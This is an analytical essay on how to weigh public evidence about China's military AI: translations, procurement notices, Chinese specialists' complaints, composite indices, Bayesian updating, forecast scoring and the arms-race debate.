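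The Chinese report, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), doesn't use *rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Varma's reading has some basis, since Xi did say "intelligent", but a remotely piloted drone is unmanned and may contain no AI. Specialists translate the Chinese word for the planned system, *zhinenghua*, as "intelligentized". The translator of a *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, keeps that awkward word because it is a technical term, whereas "intelligent" sounds like ordinary praise.

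Xinhua's English version also leaves out a passage in which Xi told ministries and local governments to support the armed forces and called for closer cooperation between civilian and military bodies. That passage may be the most useful part for anyone studying how the PLA gets technology from civilian firms. The party's control of the army comes before combat technology in the Chinese version and after it in the English.

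A speech by Xi has as much authority as any Chinese text, so this one is very strong evidence that unmanned systems are a priority. It shows little about capability, because Xi named no system, budget or date, and "gradually" implies that the work is unfinished.

Language models have made translation much cheaper. Probasco and colleagues used one to translate their 9,000 PLA requests and compared the translations with the Chinese originals during their review. This method is sensible, but a bad translation might have made a relevant request look irrelevant and kept it from reaching a human reader. Morris thinks people are still better at judging how important an author or a publication is.

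### What Chinese specialists complained about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined what Chinese defence specialists wrote about their country's difficulties with military AI. Bresnick, who also co-wrote the study of PLA requests, searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the large Chinese research database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 and selected 130 as relevant from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to military AI: 20 by writers at the PLA and its academies, 16 by writers in the defence industry and 12 by writers at civilian universities. The other 11 were by writers elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

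The complaints were often quite specific:

- **Data.** Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades, and that exercises are a poor substitute for combat data.
- **Sensors.** Authors judged Chinese sensors inferior to the best foreign ones, and underwater sensors not capable enough.
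- **Communications.** Data links were too slow or fragile to carry video from many drones, and jamming could cut them.
- **Standards and testing.** Developers built systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", with few common standards and no way to test an autonomous weapon in every situation.
- **Trust.** Authors worried that nobody could explain or predict what the software would do, and that errors could kill civilians or start a war.

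Most of the authors also thought the United States was ahead. Bresnick sees the problems with trust and network security as common to both countries, and those with data, sensors, standards and testing as more particular to China. The two groups overlap, since American officials also complain about their data. The lack of combat experience is the most distinctively Chinese problem on the list.

The way Bresnick chose the articles makes Chinese specialists look gloomier than they may be. Suppose that 40 of the 59 articles rated America ahead and none of the other 71 did. The view would have a clear majority in the sample but only 31 percent support among all 130 articles. Similarly, Bresnick reports that most of the authors feared for strategic stability, but "strategic stability" and "deterrence" were among the search terms. (The appendix gives the Chinese word for "deterrence" where it should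 give "nuclear weapons". This is probably a slip, and another search for "weapon" would have caught many of the same articles.)

Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable up to a point, but engineers often recommend better sensors even when they already have good ones. The articles also predate Chinese language models such as DeepSeek's, so the review is a useful list of problems to look for rather than a description of the PLA in 2026.

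### Is self-criticism better evidence than boasting?

People usually gain from boasting, so a claim that hurts the speaker is more believable. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2019), by a retired American intelligence officer, argues that the PLA's public self-criticism is the army "talking to itself" and not a plot to fool foreigners. The criticism rarely appears in English and never appears in the white papers meant for foreigners. Five slogans about the PLA's shortcomings had appeared 557 times in *PLA Daily* by the end of 2018, counting each article once for every slogan it used. One of them, the "Five Incapables", accuses some commanders of being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. The Pentagon's 2023 report took a similar view, describing such statements as "genuine anxieties", according to the Taipei Times (2023).

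However, criticism can also help the critic get funding. Blasko cites a navy political officer who wrote that the service would fall behind without government investment, and calls this a blatant request for money. One of the gloomiest articles in Bresnick's sample is by the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who wanted the state to fund sensor companies.

How much a complaint proves depends on how often people would make it without cause. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking it equally likely that the PLA's data are poor or adequate. If the data were poor, 80 percent of specialists would complain. If the data were adequate, 60 percent would complain anyway, because complaints attract funding:

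> Chance that the data are poor, after one complaint = 80 ÷ (80 + 60) = 57 percent

The complaint has barely changed the estimate. If complaining were risky and only 20 percent would do it without cause, the estimate would be 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80 percent.

Bresnick treats criticism as professionally dangerous, while Blasko describes it as a habit that commanders encourage. Both could be right, because repeating an approved slogan is safe but criticising a particular programme may not be. The note about paper records is therefore better evidence than another article on the "Five Incapables".

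Analysts can also check boasts. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. To match that estimate, the planners would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds, working around the clock. A large team might manage it, but the comparison doesn't show that the software's assessments were any good.

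Blasko and Gunnell recommend in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals* that analysts compare the PLA's self-assessments with its actions, since the assessments are subjective. Here the comparison supports the critics. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked suppliers for better ways to detect submarines and combine data, and in July 2026 Xi was still calling for realistic testing. The PLA evidently took some of these weaknesses seriously, though neither fact shows how large they were or whether anyone has fixed them.

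### The promise that AI will not replace commanders

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, regularly assures its readers that human commanders will keep the final decision. On New Year's Eve 2024, it recommended that humans plan and AI execute, according to The Week (2025). A later article, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned that AI might flatter commanders by confirming what they already believed.

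Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for the promise that commanders will keep the final authority. The number of articles explicitly saying so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. But the number of articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing the promise grew much less, from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which means the promise grew only slightly faster than coverage of AI in command.

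Lim used keywords and did not classify the articles by hand. One keyword, "human-in-the-loop", also occurs in American policy, so some of the 153 articles may describe American rules rather than Chinese ones. Reading a random sample of 50 would show roughly how many do.

Lim treats the promise as evidence of the institution's approved position, not of what its officers privately believe, and that seems right. Kania suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be more willing than others to take humans out of the loop. The newspaper's articles don't refute this, because the PLA could drop the policy in a war. Tenders would provide a better test, because the PLA would be spending money on the restriction if it required suppliers to build in a step where an officer confirms each target.

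Lim argues more broadly that Xi hopes machines will compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior generals, which left only Xi and one career discipline inspector on the commission. Probasco and colleagues offer some support for Lim's argument, as they found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. But the PLA's enthusiasm for AI began years before these removals, so the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

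### Who gains from a false picture

States conceal some military developments, sometimes even from foreign intelligence services. Morris recalls that in 2021 China tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe, and that the weapon's sophistication surprised American officials. In February 2025 China published rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests and unit organisation. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) predicted that the rules would reduce the number of pictures military bloggers share.

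The same state may exaggerate other things to deter an enemy. Mattis warns that some Chinese publications are deliberately distorted for this purpose. In the classic example, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same new bombers past foreign observers more than once at a 1955 Moscow air show, which encouraged American fears of a "bomber gap". Software would make such a trick easier, because a hidden operator can steer a drone that is supposedly flying itself.

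Suppliers gain by overstating what their products can do. In 2024 the American securities regulator penalised two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. The nearest Chinese military case is Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm of 266 people that had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. Sun reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned the firm from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents. Sun suspects that such firms exaggerate their abilities, but the published account doesn't reveal what was false, so the ban doesn't prove that the firm passed off ordinary software as AI.

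Officials also report what their superiors want to hear. Usually that means success, but Blasko describes how some PLA units reported problems for show, often the same ones as before, after leaders demanded that units find problems in their training. The military press called this the "problem show". A Royal Australian Air Force summary of Lim's article mentions the further danger that political pressure distorts the data on which military AI depends. A model trained on exercise reports that overstate success would reproduce the overstatement.

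Analysts and government agencies have their own interests. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials presented Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, and CSET researchers writing in Time use the case to show how selective use of data can exaggerate a threat. Dong points out that reports of PLA weakness may also help China by calming its neighbours. Advice about sources can reflect an interest too. Morris wants Congress to pay for a public translation service, which would help specialists such as Morris. A claim that serves an interest may still be right, but the interest is a good reason to ask for the underlying documents.

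### When the documents disappear

The documents a study cites are often unavailable. The PLA's requests, for example, are no longer online, and anyone with a question about a citation has to ask Probasco and colleagues. This allows some checking, but the researchers decide who can do it. Outsiders can't find a mistranslated term or a misclassified request without seeing the original document.

Foreign researchers had begun losing access to a wider range of Chinese sources earlier. CNKI holds an estimated 95 percent of academic literature in Chinese, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. CSET learned in March 2023 that its access would change, and Bresnick's copy of the search results dates from March 30. Company registers closed as well. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023)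 reported that the register Qichacha had begun requiring a Chinese phone number, which made it hard to verify many American government reports that relied on it. Some data are still for sale, and Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) described a growing market for them, but small universities and independent critics may not be able to pay.

China and the United States are both responsible for the loss. For decades an American government service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and military writing, and libraries could buy the translations. Morris writes that the CIA ended public access in stages between 2013 and 2016.

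Researchers can guard against pages disappearing by saving each one when they first read it, with its address and the date. The official PDF of the *PLA Daily* issue with the article on AGI has disappeared, for example, though copies of the article survive on other Chinese sites. For sensitive documents, researchers can publish a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, so researchers can later prove that they haven't altered the file since publishing the hash. A hash doesn't show that the document is genuine, so ideally a trusted library would hold a copy that other researchers could inspect.

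### Does publishing a study close its source?

There is some evidence that open-source research leads states to restrict the data it uses. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American research centres had prompted China to limit access to its data. According to BNN Bloomberg's account of that report, one of the studies was CSET's "Silicon Twist", which used thousands of purchasing records to examine the PLA's access to American-designed chips. ChinaTalk quotes a passage in which Chinese officials complained that such centres had used open data to justify hard-line policies.

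The closure also had other causes. The China Project dates it from September 2022, when China began to enforce rules on exporting data. The restrictions also covered financial information and youth unemployment, which have little to do with the PLA. A CSET spokeswoman, quoted by the Taipei Times (2023), said the centre had no insight into what had triggered them. The studies probably drew attention to particular databases, but China would quite likely have restricted much of this data without them.

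Researchers at CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute whose work reportedly provoked the restrictions, argue that secrecy will hurt China by making foreigners assume the worst. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) warns of miscalculation and even conflict. Although both institutes need the data for their work, their argument is sound if the missing documents would have shown weakness, as many of Bresnick's articles did. It is less persuasive if the documents would have revealed a real threat.

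PLA procurement notices stayed open to foreign readers longer than the journals did. McFaul and Bresnick were still finding PLA requests from 2026, almost four years after "Silicon Twist". This is probably because the PLA needs private companies to read its notices but loses little when foreigners can't read its journals. Sun fears that foreigners will lose access to the notices next. The PLA could require a Chinese phone number, as Qichacha does, and still keep nearly all of its bidders.

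## Combining the evidence into a national assessment

A minister who asks how far China has got with military machine learning wants one answer. Analysts have to draw it from paper counts, contracts, air-show brochures and wreckage, which differ in age and reliability and mostly measure different things. They do this in three ways. They combine the indicators into a composite index, present them side by side, or write a judgement in words and state how confident they are.

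### An index, a profile or a written judgement

An index is quick to read and, if its weights are published, easy to challenge. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that Stanford built for 36 countries. It combines 42 indicators under eight headings, such as research, economy and infrastructure, using weights from a panel of experts. The United States came first for 2023 by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom. Users can change the weights, which is probably the tool's best feature. For example, someone who thinks that papers on responsible AI are no evidence of national strength can set their weight to zero.

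None of the eight headings covers armed forces, and two of them are diversity and public opinion. The ranking is a reasonable summary of civilian activity, but quoting it as a ranking of military AI is a misuse.

The nearest military equivalent is an index of equipment for more than 180 countries from 1970 to 2015, which Meisel, Moyer and Guberlet present in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They sort tanks, ships and aircraft into technological generations, give each generation a weight, and multiply the weight by the number a country owns. In 2015 the United States had 30.5 percent of the weighted world total, Russia 9.1 percent and China 8.7 percent. Their shares of world military spending that year were 36, 4 and 13 percent. Russia could have slightly more weighted equipment than China while spending far less, because equipment accumulates over decades and a budget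 covers one year.

This method would work badly for machine learning, because an old drone with new recognition software would probably stay in the same generation. The index also leaves out training and geography, and its makers don't present it as a measure of combat power.

Schmid, whose four measures of research standing appeared earlier, refused to combine them. A country with excellent papers and few patents would get a middling score, which would hide its failure to turn research into products. Schmid also cites work by Hariolf Grupp and colleagues, who found that the choice of weights can change rankings considerably. (It doesn't always. The makers of another AI index, from Tortoise Media, tested their weights and found the order stable.)

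Keeping indicators separate leaves readers without an overall assessment, so many will make their own by counting the indicators on which each state ranks first. That count is also an index, one that weights every indicator equally and ignores the margins between states.

Janes, a defence intelligence company, publishes a different kind of profile, the *Military Capability Assessment Matrix*. It gives each country 21 grades, covering land, air and sea in seven categories such as air defence and logistics. Analysts work through about 220 questions and choose from five levels. They grade each force against its own country's needs, so "High" means an advantage over the threats that country faces. A small state with weak neighbours could get a "High" while a great power with much better equipment got a "Medium", so Janes warns against using the grades to compare countries. Grading against a country's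 own threats suits military software, because its performance depends so much on the opponent.

A written judgement can draw on non-numerical evidence, such as a wrecked drone or an engineer's complaint. The best-known example is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The assessment gives the date of its latest information, 14 March 2026, so readers at least know how old the judgement is. It concentrates on threats over the following year.

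American agencies share a scale for expressing likelihood in words. "Likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the quality of the evidence. An analyst could give the same 60 percent chance with high confidence after studying hundreds of similar cases, or with low confidence after reading one brochure.

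Outsiders cannot rerun a written judgement, and its careful wording can shield untestable claims from criticism. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that advanced microchips "will almost certainly underwrite" the PLA's ambitions for AI. The sentence gives no date, and any modern army that wants AI will need good chips, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against it.

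For military machine learning, a written judgement is still the best of the three, provided its writers publish the separate indicators alongside it. The most informative evidence about use, such as code recovered from a wreck, doesn't fit into an index. A writer can also say that something is unknown, whereas someone building an index has to fill the gap with a number or drop the indicator.

### How the weights choose the winner

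Schmid's figures for 2017 and 2018 show how much an index depends on its maker's choices. The table scales each measure so that the leading country scores 1.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact papers | 1 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration network | 1 | 0.63 |
| Patents, adjusted for quality | 0.34 | 1 |
| Organisations | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.84 | 0.75 |

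With equal weights the United States leads. Now let patents carry a share *w* of the weight, while the other three measures divide the rest equally. China's average on those three is 0.67:

> United States = (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.34
>
> China = (1 − *w*) × 0.67 + *w* × 1

The two scores are equal when *w* is about 0.34, so China leads if patents get more than about a third of the weight. An analyst who cared more about inventions than articles could easily justify giving patents 40 percent, which would put China ahead by 0.80 to 0.74.

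The tipping point moves if the other measures don't share the remaining weight equally. It falls to 19 percent if all of that weight goes to organisations, where China is close behind the United States, and rises to 42 percent if it all goes to papers. Reporting how often each country leads is more informative than reporting either ranking. If every possible division of the weights were equally likely, the United States would lead in about 70 percent of them and China in about 30 percent.

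Scaling matters as much as weighting. On the four indicators, the United States ranked first, first, second and first, and China ranked second, fifth, first and second. If the index averaged these ranks instead of the countries' scores, patents would need two-thirds of the weight before China led, because China's nearly threefold lead in patents would count for only one place.

Errors in the component measures can matter more than either choice. Schmid's network measure, for example, mostly reflects the size of a research system. Replacing it with the rough densities calculated earlier, on which Russia leads by far, gives China 0.60 and the United States 0.59 with equal weights. The densities also have faults, so this result does not prove that China was ahead in 2018. But the American lead disappears when one of the four measures is replaced, which makes it an unsafe basis for policy.

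### How far one notice should move an estimate

Arithmetic helps with written judgements too, even when the inputs are guesses. An analyst starts with a prior, which is the estimate before the new evidence arrives. Say that one in five systems of a certain kind eventually reaches the troops, so the prior is 20 percent. The PLA then publishes a request for one. Requests are a little more common for systems that will be fielded than for those that won't, perhaps 1.5 times as common:

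> Odds before = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
>
> Odds after = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
>
> Chance after = 0.375 ÷ 1.375 = about 27 percent

The request moves the estimate by only seven points because armies also publish requests for many things they never field.

If five news sites report the request, the estimate should stay at 27 percent. Once the analyst has read the notice, the stories are just as likely to appear whether or not the system will be fielded, so each one multiplies the odds by 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each story would wrongly give 65 percent. A story should change the estimate only if it adds information, for example if a reporter calls the supplier and learns that it has delivered the system.

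Repetition of this kind is common in the literature on Chinese military AI. CSET researchers published their study of PLA requests in February 2026. A month later the same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, drew on PLA requests in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), which The Decoder summarised in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A reader who found all three might mistake them for independent sources that agree. Similarly, Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* both quote ODNI's description of China as "the most capable competitor" in AI, so they should be counted as one judgement. Some borrowing is harder to notice. Probasco and colleagues take part of their account of PLA doctrine from the Pentagon,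 so the two can't confirm each other on that subject.

Analysts have to judge really new evidence in light of what they already know. For instance, perhaps half of the requested systems that reach the troops leave a public award notice, compared with a fifth of the others. An award then multiplies the odds that a system reaches the troops by 2.5, raising the estimate from 27 to 48 percent. If no award appears after a reasonable time, the odds are multiplied by 50/80 and the estimate drops to 19 percent, about where it began.

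Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, but the exercise is still useful because analysts must ask how often they would see the same evidence if their conclusion were wrong.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

An estimate for one system does not show what an army gains from having it. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces that can afford a new way of fighting often fail to make the organisational changes it requires. Britain, for example, commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had gone further in building fleets around carriers.

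Much machine-learning software is cheap by military standards, so if Horowitz is right, how well a state adopts it should depend mainly on organisation. A military has to share data between services that are often reluctant to do so, decide who may act on a program's recommendations, and promote people who understand the technology.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, add most to a country's power when they spread through many industries. That takes decades, and it depends on a large supply of competent engineers more than on a few leading laboratories. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical research, but the United States overtook its rivals partly by training mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools. Ding has also argued that China is better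 at producing new technology than at spreading it. If so, counts of papers and patents overstate China's strength.

Two objections seem serious. First, both theories rest largely on changes that took years or decades, while a software update can reach thousands of machines in a day. Second, invention matters more when only the inventor has the new capability. A secret model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks could be decisive even if used poorly. Adoption should therefore count most where rivals have roughly equal models, and less where one side is far ahead and can keep its model secret.

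Measuring adoption means looking for signs that an army has changed its habits:

| What adoption needs | Public signs | How they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | New posts, units and approval rules | A new office may have no authority |
| Training | Courses, job adverts, exercise reports | Attendance isn't skill |
| Data | Labelling contracts, common standards | The data may be unusable |
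| Doctrine | Manuals that give software a definite task | The best manuals are often secret |
| Routine use | Repeat orders, maintenance contracts, numbers of regular users | One keen unit may not be typical |

Access is the easiest measure of adoption to count and the least informative. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its workforce of millions. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the first reviews were mixed and users had many questions. If, of 1,000 people with accounts, 600 logged in at least once, 150 used the site every week and 40 changed how they do some part of their job, an official could truthfully report an adoption rate of 100, 60, 15 or 4 percent.

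Better access to data may be the best early sign that a military will use machine learning. In a July 2026 report for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined what stops armed forces from using decision-support software more widely, and they stressed access to data as an obstacle. A military whose services have begun to share records is probably closer to using machine learning than one that has bought another model.

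Probasco and colleagues note that many of the PLA's purchasing requests are open only to firms that have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest suppliers. The requirement isn't universal, since the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. Still, the three-year requirement suggests that the PLA hasn't fully adapted its purchasing habits to its wish to buy from young firms.

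### Where current assessments of China and the United States part

In the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, published on 23 December 2025, officials were more sceptical about AI in the body than in the summary. In the summary, they wrote that China was accelerating its development of military technology, including AI. Further on, they judged the AI features that Chinese firms had displayed at the 2024 Zhuhai air show to be either aspirational or modest. Firms advertised unmanned systems that used AI to navigate and to coordinate with each other, but people generally still had to program fixed targets beforehand, steer remotely or supply a lot of other input. The PLA was also still working out its doctrine for AI-enabled war.

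The Department of War found faster progress outside the armed forces. Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024, although Chinese developers were short of the best chips. (DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips.) DefenseScoop put the finding about language models in its headline, where a hurried reader could mistake progress by companies and universities for progress by the PLA.

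This is decent evidence about 2024, but it may be out of date because the field changes quickly. An air show is also an imperfect guide to the PLA's capabilities, since firms display what they want to sell and the PLA may not show its best systems.

Probasco and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion in February 2026. They found that the PLA was experimenting across every domain of war, but left open how much it had adopted. The same researchers went further in Foreign Affairs. According to The Decoder's summary, they think the United States is still ahead in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. The PLA lacks combat experience and is short of data such as classified pictures of military equipment and the signatures of different radars. But they expect its quick, cheap experiments to speed up learning even when individual systems fail, which would help China keep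 the gap narrow.

That last step is plausible, but requests alone aren't enough evidence for it. A unit that runs twenty short trials learns from them only if somebody records the failures honestly and the next unit reads the record.

*Peace Disease* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the PLA does this well. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, many with direct experience of the PLA. They warn of divided command, because a political commissar shares authority with each commander, and of corruption that could include faked training certificates and maintenance records. They also expect the PLA to struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and hitting unplanned targets. This is relevant because faster targeting is one of the main things armies want from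 machine learning.

The length of Jones and colleagues' list is weak evidence because they set out to collect weaknesses, to balance studies that dwell on Chinese strengths. They acknowledge that the American military would also face serious problems in a war between major powers.

Other critics think the intelligence agencies underestimate America's adversaries. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) makes this argument mainly about cyberattacks and Taiwan, so it doesn't settle whether the agencies underestimate adversaries' military AI. ODNI's phrase "the most capable competitor" doesn't indicate the size of the gap.

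CSET's researchers and the Pentagon agree that American companies had the best models and that the PLA was trying AI in many roles. The disagreement is over whether software can make up for weak officers. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that it can. Horowitz's theory suggests that it cannot, because an army needs capable and trusted officers to get much out of new technology. A program may offer a commander three good options in a minute, but the gain is small if the commander then waits an hour for the commissar to agree. The PLA could test this by running unscripted exercises with and without the software, but outsiders would probably not see the results.

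On the public evidence, the United States probably has more machine learning in operational use than China. The strongest evidence is the Maven Smart System, which American forces have used on a large scale in Iran. Confidence in this judgement should be low to moderate, because China hasn't been at war, so there would be no combat footage of its AI whether or not it had fielded any. The judgement also doesn't establish who would have the advantage near Taiwan, where distance, numbers and missiles might matter far more than software.

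### How earlier forecasts have fared

Official assessments rarely contain a forecast about military AI that anyone could score. The Cipher Brief reports ODNI's 2026 judgement that China aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, and Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reported the same aim from the 2025 edition. Both editions describe an aim rather than forecast whether China will achieve it, and people will still disagree in 2030 about what leadership means. Similarly, the Pentagon's statement that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 describes China's expectation rather than forecasting its ability.

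Eric Schmidt made a bolder forecast in November 2017, when he chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board. He predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. In December 2025 the Pentagon still described American language models as leading the field, so by that standard Schmidt was wrong. But China was by then well ahead in the number of AI papers and patents, so a defender could call the forecast correct. Schmidt hadn't named a measure, so the verdict again depends on how much weight each one gets.

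Armed forces' promises about their own programmes are easier to check. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the Army fell far short. In July 2017 the Pentagon announced that Project Maven's algorithms would be in a war zone by the end of the year, and they were. In August 2023 it promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but press reports at the deadline put the number in the hundreds.

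We can't estimate a success rate from three well-known cases. But the one promise the Pentagon kept was for software that analysed video from drones it already flew, while the other two required large numbers of new machines and units ready to use them. This difference is suggestive, and it is consistent with Horowitz's work.

The Pentagon's reports on China have a clearer record on nuclear warheads. The 2020 edition put China's stockpile in the low 200s and projected that it would at least double within a decade. The 2022 edition put it above 400. The forecast was correct because it gave only a minimum, but it badly misled anyone who planned for a slow doubling. American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s were too high, so analysts can't apply a standard correction.

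Analysts could make their judgements easier to check by attaching a percentage, a date and a test to each one. A common way of scoring such forecasts is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

> Score = average of (stated chance − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each an 80 percent chance scores 0.28, and one who gave each 60 percent scores 0.24. A forecaster who claimed no knowledge and gave each 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the first forecaster's score.

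A usable forecast about the PLA might give a 40 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, public notices will show at least three units reordering target-recognition software from the same supplier. Outsiders could check this without secret information. The forecaster should specify in advance how to score the forecast if China closes the notices to foreigners before then.

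## Whether the evidence shows an arms race

Many writers say that countries are in an AI arms race, but often they mean only that several countries are working on the same technology. Testing the claim requires a definition precise enough that evidence could show the claim is wrong. In an arms race, rivals arm unusually fast, each in response to the other. The claim is wrong if one of them is arming at an ordinary pace, or if both would arm just as fast without a rival.

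*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race to AI. Under Wallace's definition, two or more states must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than domestic pressure. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at over 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some use none.

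### How one side's overestimate raises both sides' spending

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. Let *x* be country A's yearly military spending and *y* be country B's:

> Change in A's spending = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
>
> Change in B's spending = *lx* − *by* + *h*

State A spends more when state B does, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. The cost of A's own forces limits its spending, with strength *a*. Everything else that makes A arm, such as an old grievance, is included in *g*. The corresponding terms for B are *l*, *b* and *h*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, restraint outweighs reaction and spending settles at a steady level. If *kl* is greater, any rise in spending leads to further rises.

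Suppose that both countries react with strength 0.2 and hold back with strength 0.4, and that *g* and *h* are both 20. If each spends 100, the change is 20 − 40 + 20 = 0, so spending stays at 100. Now A's analysts start to overestimate B's spending by half, while B's analysts make no mistakes:

| Year | A spends | B spends | What A thinks B spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 150 |
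| 2 | 116 | 102 | 153 |
| 3 | 120 | 104 | 157 |
| Eventually | 140 | 120 | 180 |

A's mistake raises B's spending by a fifth, even though B always knew A's true spending. A's estimate of B's spending also rises from 150 to 180, which seems to confirm A's fears. If both countries overestimated each other's spending by half, each would end up spending 200. If each thought the other was spending double the true amount, both would add 20 every year without limit, so large enough overestimates can make a stable rivalry unstable.

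Real governments are less predictable than Richardson's equations imply. A government that overestimates its rival might give up competing or propose an agreement. Richardson found that the equations closely fitted the spending of the two European alliances just before 1914, but he had only a handful of yearly figures, and other models might have fitted them too. The equations are most useful for showing why measurement errors matter. CSET's contract data can support two estimates of Chinese military AI spending that differ by a factor of more than 20, so an error of half would be modest.

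### Who sees a race and who doesn't

Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, see a race in autonomous weapons, with the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors. They warn that the technology is advancing without enough public debate, and that it will probably spread quickly, help terrorists and authoritarian rulers, and be vulnerable to hacking and malfunction. The Dutch peace organisation PAX saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race" in the same year, according to Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* (2019).

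These are good reasons to worry about autonomous weapons, but a list of leading developers doesn't show who is reacting to whom. South Korea is worried about North Korea, and most of Europe is worried about Russia, so South Korea and the European Union are not arming against each other. To show an arms race by Wallace's definition, Haner and Garcia would need to show two rivals arming faster at the same time.

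Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it is far too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre prefers "security dilemma", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

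Scharre still considers the competition dangerous. Armies might automate more and more decisions because each fears being slower than the other, which Scharre is willing to call an arms race in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. They might also rush their testing. Schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. There was no race in that case, so it is evidence about deadlines more than about rivalry, but fear of a rival can obviously create deadlines too.

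Scharre held the same position in October 2025, saying in an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" and that AI made up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre called it an "adoption competition", arguing that a lead of six to twelve months in the best models means little to a military at least five years behind them. Two months later, Defense One published another interview under the title *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025).

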